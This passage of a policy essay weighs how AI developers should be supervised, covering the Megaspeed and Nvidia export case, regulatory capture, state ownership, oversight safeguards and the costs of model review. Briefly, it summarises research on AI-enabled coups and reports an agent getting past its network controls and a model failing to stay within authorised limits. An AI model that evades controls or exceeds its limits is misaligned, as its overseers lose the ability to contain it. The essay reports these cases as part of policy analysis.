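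The official dates of the smuggling inquiry come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which Business Today summarises in *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Many of the more serious claims remain unproven.

| Question | Established | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed smuggle chips? | Commerce began investigating in 2024, and Justice later took over the criminal inquiry. The joint statement announced no charges. | Officials suspect diversion to China. Megaspeed denies it. |
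| Was Alice Huang a spy? | Jensen Huang admitted the affair. | US officials reportedly think so. Beijing calls the claim groundless. |
| Did Commerce go easy on Nvidia? | Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026. | The Times reported that Commerce gave up the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. |
| Did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have a private interest? | House Democrats are investigating. | They want to know whether Nvidia holdings linked to his family influenced him. |
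| Why did Trump intervene? | He pressed the board to reinstate Huang. | His motive is unclear. |

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by Commerce, Nvidia and the Malaysian authorities had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. But the criminal inquiry was still open almost a year later, so the reported inspection results don't clear the company.

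The transfer of the case is weak evidence of favouritism, because bringing criminal charges is Justice's job. The long wait before the blacklisting is more suspicious, since Commerce can blacklist a foreign company without a conviction. The Head Topics column *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* alleges that Commerce ignored Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's calls to act and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's warnings. But the delay could also have an innocent explanation, such as not wanting to alert suspects during the criminal inquiry.

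The administration also had a financial reason to favour exports. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The government would therefore make money from sales it was also supposed to police. In a post quoted in Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips*, Trump said the policy would protect national security and benefit workers and taxpayers. By May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

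Some of the response supports the case for elected control. A Republican committee chairman, Brian Mast, released the licensing records, and members of both parties pushed for tighter export rules. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed 25 days after the Times story, following an inquiry that began in 2024. Politicians can act quickly once the public is watching. But most decisions about AI will never make the front page, and a good supervisor has to act without waiting for a scandal.

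### Capture in both directions

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it supervises instead of the public. In a 1971 paper, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the standard American example, let no new company join the major national airlines from 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

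A frontier developer could likewise support safety rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Anthropic has drafted its own bill and, if it passes, will have helped write the law that supervises it. However, according to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Most small rivals would be exempt, so capture is more likely to appear in other provisions, such as the override of some state laws or the high standard for stopping a model. Members of Congress can still use a company's draft if someone with no stake in the result checks each clause.

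Officials can also pressure companies without issuing an order. No law lets a president choose Nvidia's chief executive, but Nvidia needs the government's permission for many of its exports, so its directors had good reason to listen to Trump even if he never threatened them. OpenAI was in a similar position in June when officials asked it to limit access to GPT-5.6.

Informal pressure is quick, and it may be harmless when an official asks a developer to fix an obvious fault. But it leaves no written reasons to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. That rule would help a critic whose suppliers dropped it under official pressure, but it wouldn't obviously apply to a request to rehire an executive.

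Capture and pressure can also reinforce each other. A company might do the president a favour in the hope of easier treatment, and an official might offer easier treatment in exchange for a favour. The public record doesn't show such a bargain over Nvidia, but one would be difficult to detect because these contacts are secret.

### If the state ran the project itself

State ownership is the fullest form of elected control. Its best-known advocate is probably Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted a government-led project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that a start-up could neither protect superintelligence from foreign spies nor be trusted to command it. He was not necessarily calling for formal nationalisation, since he expected companies to work closely with the state, much as defence contractors do. In November 2024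 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Critics worry mainly about concentrated power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that merging the developers would remove the competition that limits each of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could use this power to seize a country. Today, anyone attempting a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse. A leader with AI systems that can do their jobs, and that obey only the leader, would need far fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups* applies the same argument to company executives, so private ownership doesn't remove the danger.

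The Anthropic dispute makes this worry more concrete. The company refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, both of which would be very useful to someone trying to rule by force. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, no outside company could have refused or sued.

Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that elected officials are in control. Harry Truman was vice president during the Manhattan Project, but he received a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

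### Which safeguards would have helped?

To protect some agencies from presidents, American law used to let presidents dismiss those agencies' commissioners only for serious failings. The Supreme Court largely ended this on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, after Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. The ruling overturned a decision that had let Congress shield the members of certain independent agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

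The Court left an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that issues stop orders would almost certainly not qualify. A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better chance, which is another reason to separate testing from enforcement. But a court might decide that testing for the government is executive work too.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | Megaspeed and Nvidia | Cost |
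|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Could have refused to approve the designation | Could have blacklisted Megaspeed without waiting for Lutnick | Slower decisions that voters find harder to blame on anyone |
| Protection from dismissal | Officials could have objected more safely | Investigators could have resisted pressure to drop the case | Also protects bad officials; now mostly unavailable for agency heads |
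| Prior approval by a judge | Pentagon would have had to defend its evidence first | Little use, because there was no order to approve | Hours to weeks of delay; gives an unelected judge the decision |
| Published reasons | Would have exposed the weak memorandum sooner | Useful only if Commerce also had to explain inaction | Drafting time and some risk to secrets |
| Inspector general | Could have checked when and why officials wrote the memorandum | Could have examined Commerce's contacts with Nvidia's lawyers | Inquiries take months and can't reverse a decision |
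| Reports to Congress | Limited use while the president's party held both houses | Could have revealed the delay before the press did | Little delay, but some staff time and risk of leaks |

Prior approval by a judge would have helped Anthropic most, although the two rulings show that the result might have depended on the judge. Judge Lin ruled 176 days after the company received notice on 4 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, even though it called the questions "novel and difficult". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court didn't want to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict. A judge might be just as cautious if asked for permission first, but officials would at least have to write down their reasons before acting.

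Judges can do much less about phone calls and inaction, which were the main problems in the Nvidia affair. Congress could require the supervising agency to log its contacts with developers and the White House and send the log to the relevant committees every month. Keeping the log would take officials some time and might discourage a few useful conversations. But with such a log, Congress would have known whether Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce before the department gave up the Megaspeed case.

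An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government department, could check that log against emails and phone records. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. The Commerce Department's inspector general also couldn't investigate what Trump said to Nvidia's directors.

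The safest watchdogs are those the president can't dismiss. The head of the GAO serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress, but because Congress holds that power, the GAO can't enforce the law. State attorneys general can, and most answer to their own voters. They may also sue a company to win the next election, and fifty of them could make conflicting demands on a developer. But letting them enforce a federal AI law would keep some enforcement going if a president decided to protect a friend.

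## What does supervision cost in innovation, and when is it worth it?

Asking a judge first, publishing reasons and logging phone calls would all protect developers from politicians, but they take time. Delay is the most obvious drawback of supervision, and there are at least five others.

| Cost | Who bears it | When it is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The developer, and customers who wait for a better model | When the agency is short of staff |
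| Compliance work | The developer, then its customers through higher prices | When several authorities want the same facts in different forms |
| Leaked secrets | The developer, or everyone if a thief gets a dangerous model's weights | When inspectors keep copies of models |
| Fewer entrants | Start-ups and the people who would have bought from them | When small companies have the same duties as large ones |
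| Activity moved abroad | Local workers, taxpayers and customers | When a developer can avoid the law by moving |
| Research never attempted | Future users, who won't know what they missed | When nobody can predict what officials will approve |

Some of the developer's losses are gains for other companies. If customers buy from a rival during a review, the developer loses the revenue, but the customers lose only the difference in value between the two products.

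Compliance is hardest on small companies because much of it costs the same whatever a company's size. A safety team that costs $5 million a year would take about 0.01% of the revenue of a developer earning $47 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $50 million.

Moving abroad helps a developer only if the law depends on where the developer works. The EU's rules apply to anyone who offers a model there, so a company can avoid them only by giving up European customers. Some companies have withheld particular products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. People outside the EU could still use the model.

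### Faster drug reviews and one expensive mistake

Drug regulation provides good evidence on delay because the United States sped up its reviews without openly lowering its standards. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which hires reviewers with the money and aims to meet deadlines. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, report that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall between 1991 and 2002 to the law, with most of its effect coming in the first five years.

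*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It gives about 56,000 years as an "extreme upper bound" on the life lost to drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. The estimate of years saved comes from converting economic benefits into years of life, not from counting actual patients.

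The estimate of the losses may be far too low because it relies on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report. One example is Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA approved in 1999. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used the records of a large Californian health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease. If 44% of them were fatal and each death took away about 16 years of life, even the lower figure means more than 600,000 lost years. That is about twice the highest estimate of the years of life that faster reviews had saved.

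The Vioxx case shows that a single rare mistake can outweigh years of gains from faster review, which matters for AI because the main reason to review models is to prevent rare disasters. However, another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to harm from delay. A patient with an untreated disease may die during a ten-month delay, while most AI users can keep using an existing model. The harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it.

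### Why nuclear plants became so expensive

Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power, as the Breakthrough Institute does in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. The think tank IFP says most observers blame growing regulation for making plants harder to build. It supports this with a finding from MIT researchers that "indirect" costs caused 72% of the cost increase in American plants.

That finding comes from *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which split the cost of a standard reactor into 61 parts and compared costs in 1976 and 1987. Safety rules increased indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, but so did poor management. In interviews from the period, construction workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, for example because they had no tools or materials.

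The same researchers modelled the direct cost of the containment building, the airtight structure around a reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and checks interfering with work on site. This category includes the government's resident inspectors, a practice an AI agency might want to copy. Safety rules could account for more than 30%, since some design changes also had safety aims. But the building made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the 30% may not apply to the whole plant.

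An AI developer can usually fix a fault more cheaply than a builder can replace concrete. Anthropic, for example, trained a new filter for Fable within three weeks. The nuclear industry's experience is more relevant when rules change midway through a project, because a new requirement could force a developer to repeat months of training.

Accidents can also cause regulatory costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that productivity in nuclear construction fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident therefore caused some of the cost of the rules that followed.

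### Data protection and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, may be a closer parallel to AI because it regulates software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that over a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and that the rate of new entries fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, which suggests that the law didn't just remove bad ideas. Using an economic model, the paper estimates that users lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

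But a response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the study has no control group and that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time. More than 100,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had already been shrinking and lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law.

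The law probably had some effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not reach developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect, but it gives little reason to attribute a third of all exits to GDPR.

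On investment, a 2021 study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman has a better design because it compares European technology start-ups with American ones. After GDPR, the European start-ups raised less venture capital relative to the American ones. If investors moved that money to American start-ups, the worldwide loss of investment was smaller than Europe's.

Most apps come from small developers, while the AI bills discussed here mainly target companies that spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A law with a low compute threshold and no financial threshold could affect AI start-ups much as GDPR affected app developers.

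### Aviation grew while it became safer

Jay Clayton thinks AI should follow aviation's example. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC, as quoted by Asianet Newsable.

He is right about the result. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Annual passenger numbers rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

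Industry leaders asked for the first federal aviation law, passed in 1926, because they believed that aircraft wouldn't reach their commercial potential until the government made them safer. Regulation doesn't deserve all the credit for aviation's growth, since jet engines also became more reliable and tickets much cheaper.

Aviation is an awkward example for Clayton, because the government has to certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and the administration has no such plan for AI models. Supporters of supervision should also worry that the comparison fails, because aviation regulators learned from many separate crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, and could apply the lessons to designs that stayed in use for decades. An AI agency would have fewer accidents to learn from, and the first serious one might be very large.

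### When does a review pay?

A review is worth its cost when

p × e × H > d × V + C

Here p is the chance that a model causes a catastrophe without review, e is the share of that risk that review removes, and H is the harm in dollars. On the other side, d is the number of days of delay, V is the value lost per day and C is the cost of compliance.

Suppose a developer earns $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, and a review delays its new model by 30 days. If the delay costs the developer 10% of its revenue during that time, it loses about $12.9 million a day, or $386 million in total. If the review halves the risk and C is set aside, the break-even value of p is $386 million divided by half of H.

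| Harm from the catastrophe | Break-even p, 30-day delay | Break-even p, 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 77% | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 7.7% | 15% |
| $100 billion | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | 0.15% |

On these assumptions, preventing a harm of $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage, would justify a month's delay only if the model were more likely than not to cause that harm. A case for reviewing the largest developers' models therefore has to rest on much bigger disasters, shorter delays or a lower cost per day of delay.

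The 0.8% chance of a $100 billion harm applies to a single model. If the five large American developers released 60 leading models a year and each carried that risk, the world could expect such a disaster about every two years. Anyone who thinks this is far too pessimistic has reason to prefer reviewing only the models with the most worrying test results.

The value of e depends on what the reviewers can do. If they can only write a report that the developer may ignore, e might be a tenth, and the break-even for a $100 billion harm rises to almost 4%. The delay can also be much shorter than the review, and d may be zero if officials test a model while the developer is still preparing to release it.

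Government testing would add less than half a percent to the cost of the delay. Ten reviewers for a month, at the salaries estimated earlier, plus $1 million of computing power would cost about $1.3 million. One extra week of waiting would cost this developer $90 million, more than a year's pay for 180 reviewers. Understaffing the agency would therefore cost far more in delays than it saved in pay.

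Revenue is only a rough measure of social value. It overstates the loss if customers buy from a rival or keep using an older model, and also because it includes money spent on chips and electricity that would be useful elsewhere. It understates the loss if the model is worth far more to customers than its price, or if it would have found security flaws before criminals did. The 10% is an assumption, and doubling it doubles every break-even figure.

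### Would a month's delay let China catch up?

Dario Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and replies that nobody seems able to say how large a lead would be enough.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Inc. Russia reports that NIST put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, and Ahmed (2026) puts the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Open-weight models from any country are closer, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

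| Estimated gap | Share used up by 30 days | Share used up by 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Four months (open-weight models) | 25% | 49% |
| Seven months (Chinese models, average) | 14% | 28% |
| Eight months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 12% | 25% |
| Nine months (high estimate for Chinese models) | 11% | 22% |

The US lead looks much smaller on other measures. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on one benchmark in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But a 3% difference in scores is hard to convert into a lead in months, and only three of the benchmark's top 15 models were Chinese. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a LessWrong post, argues that models trained on a rival's answers do better on benchmarks than on less common tasks, so scores understate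 the gap.

Even estimates of the gap in months depend on the method. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the next better American model gives a different gap from comparing it with the next worse one.

In the table, a delayed release also counts as a delay to all of the developer's work. But during a release review, the developer can still use the model internally and train the next one. If every model waits 30 days, customers get each one 30 days later, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. They would add up if development had to stop during each review, and a developer with three reviews a year would then lose 90 days of development.

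Delaying an American release might even slow some rivals. If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, as American companies allege, they have to wait for the release too. Chinese developers also face checks before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

Closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models. A 60-day review uses up half of it, so a closed developer could lose some customers. The short lead also limits what the review achieves, because a similar model may be free to download a few months later. The extra time is then useful only if hospitals, banks and software companies use it to fix their weaknesses.

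Qian thinks most worries about China's advantages beyond its current models are exaggerated, though some people worry about these advantages more than about the models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. That figure doesn't show where new graduates are going, but any change in where they go would be too slow to matter during a 30-day review.

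The competition argument is much stronger against a long national pause. The Associated Press reports that a new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. The proposal could find support, since 64% of Americans polled in September said AI was developing too fast. But a one-year halt in the United States alone would be longer than every average gap in the table. Supporters would have to get China to stop too, or argue that a Chinese lead was less dangerous than continuing.

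### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies have already accepted delays of this length voluntarily. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

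After another agent got past its network controls on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and testing its most capable models and on any use of them with tools, without giving an end date. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

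These pauses suggest that a few weeks' delay is not always ruinous. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A pause in training can erode a company's technical lead more than a review of a finished model, because it delays work on later models.

A company that pauses voluntarily, however, can choose when to pause, keep its secrets, and resume when a rival gets too close. A government review takes away those choices, so a delay of the same length may harm the company more.

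The pauses are also weak evidence that companies will delay enough without a law. A developer bears only part of the harm, so it will probably pause too briefly even if it judges the danger correctly. Most of these pauses came after incidents, whereas a pre-release review is supposed to happen before them.

### Unknown probabilities and invisible harms

Supporters of supervision can use the cost-benefit test to justify almost any measure, because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, p, and a large enough harm, H, makes up for a tiny p. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess safety rules. A 30-day review would then pass the test if the chance of extinction were one in 100 million, and a year's delay would pass at about one in 8.5 million. Nobody could gather enough evidence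 to show that the risk was below either threshold.

Opponents of supervision can make the same kind of argument against it. About 60 million people die each year. If a future model would halve that number, each month of delay would lead to about 2.5 million more deaths, and even a small chance of such a model would seem to rule out any review.

Under both calculations, a guess can determine the policy. A better approach is to explain how the harm would happen and what evidence would change the estimate. If a model repeatedly fails to break into a copy of a hospital's network, the estimate of that risk should fall. A review is of no use to a supporter whose estimate never falls or an opponent whose estimate never rises, whatever the tests show.

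Opponents of supervision have a political advantage because a developer can tell Congress how many sales it lost during a review, but a prevented disaster has no victims who can testify. Thalidomide is a rare exception, because other countries sold the drug and Americans could see the harm they had avoided. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The delay looked like bureaucracy until doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. The United States had only 17 known cases.

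AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so there may be no such comparison. An agency could show some of the benefit by publishing the serious faults that its reviewers found and developers fixed before release, once publishing them no longer helps attackers. It should also publish how many days each review delayed release, since users who go without a useful model don't usually testify either.
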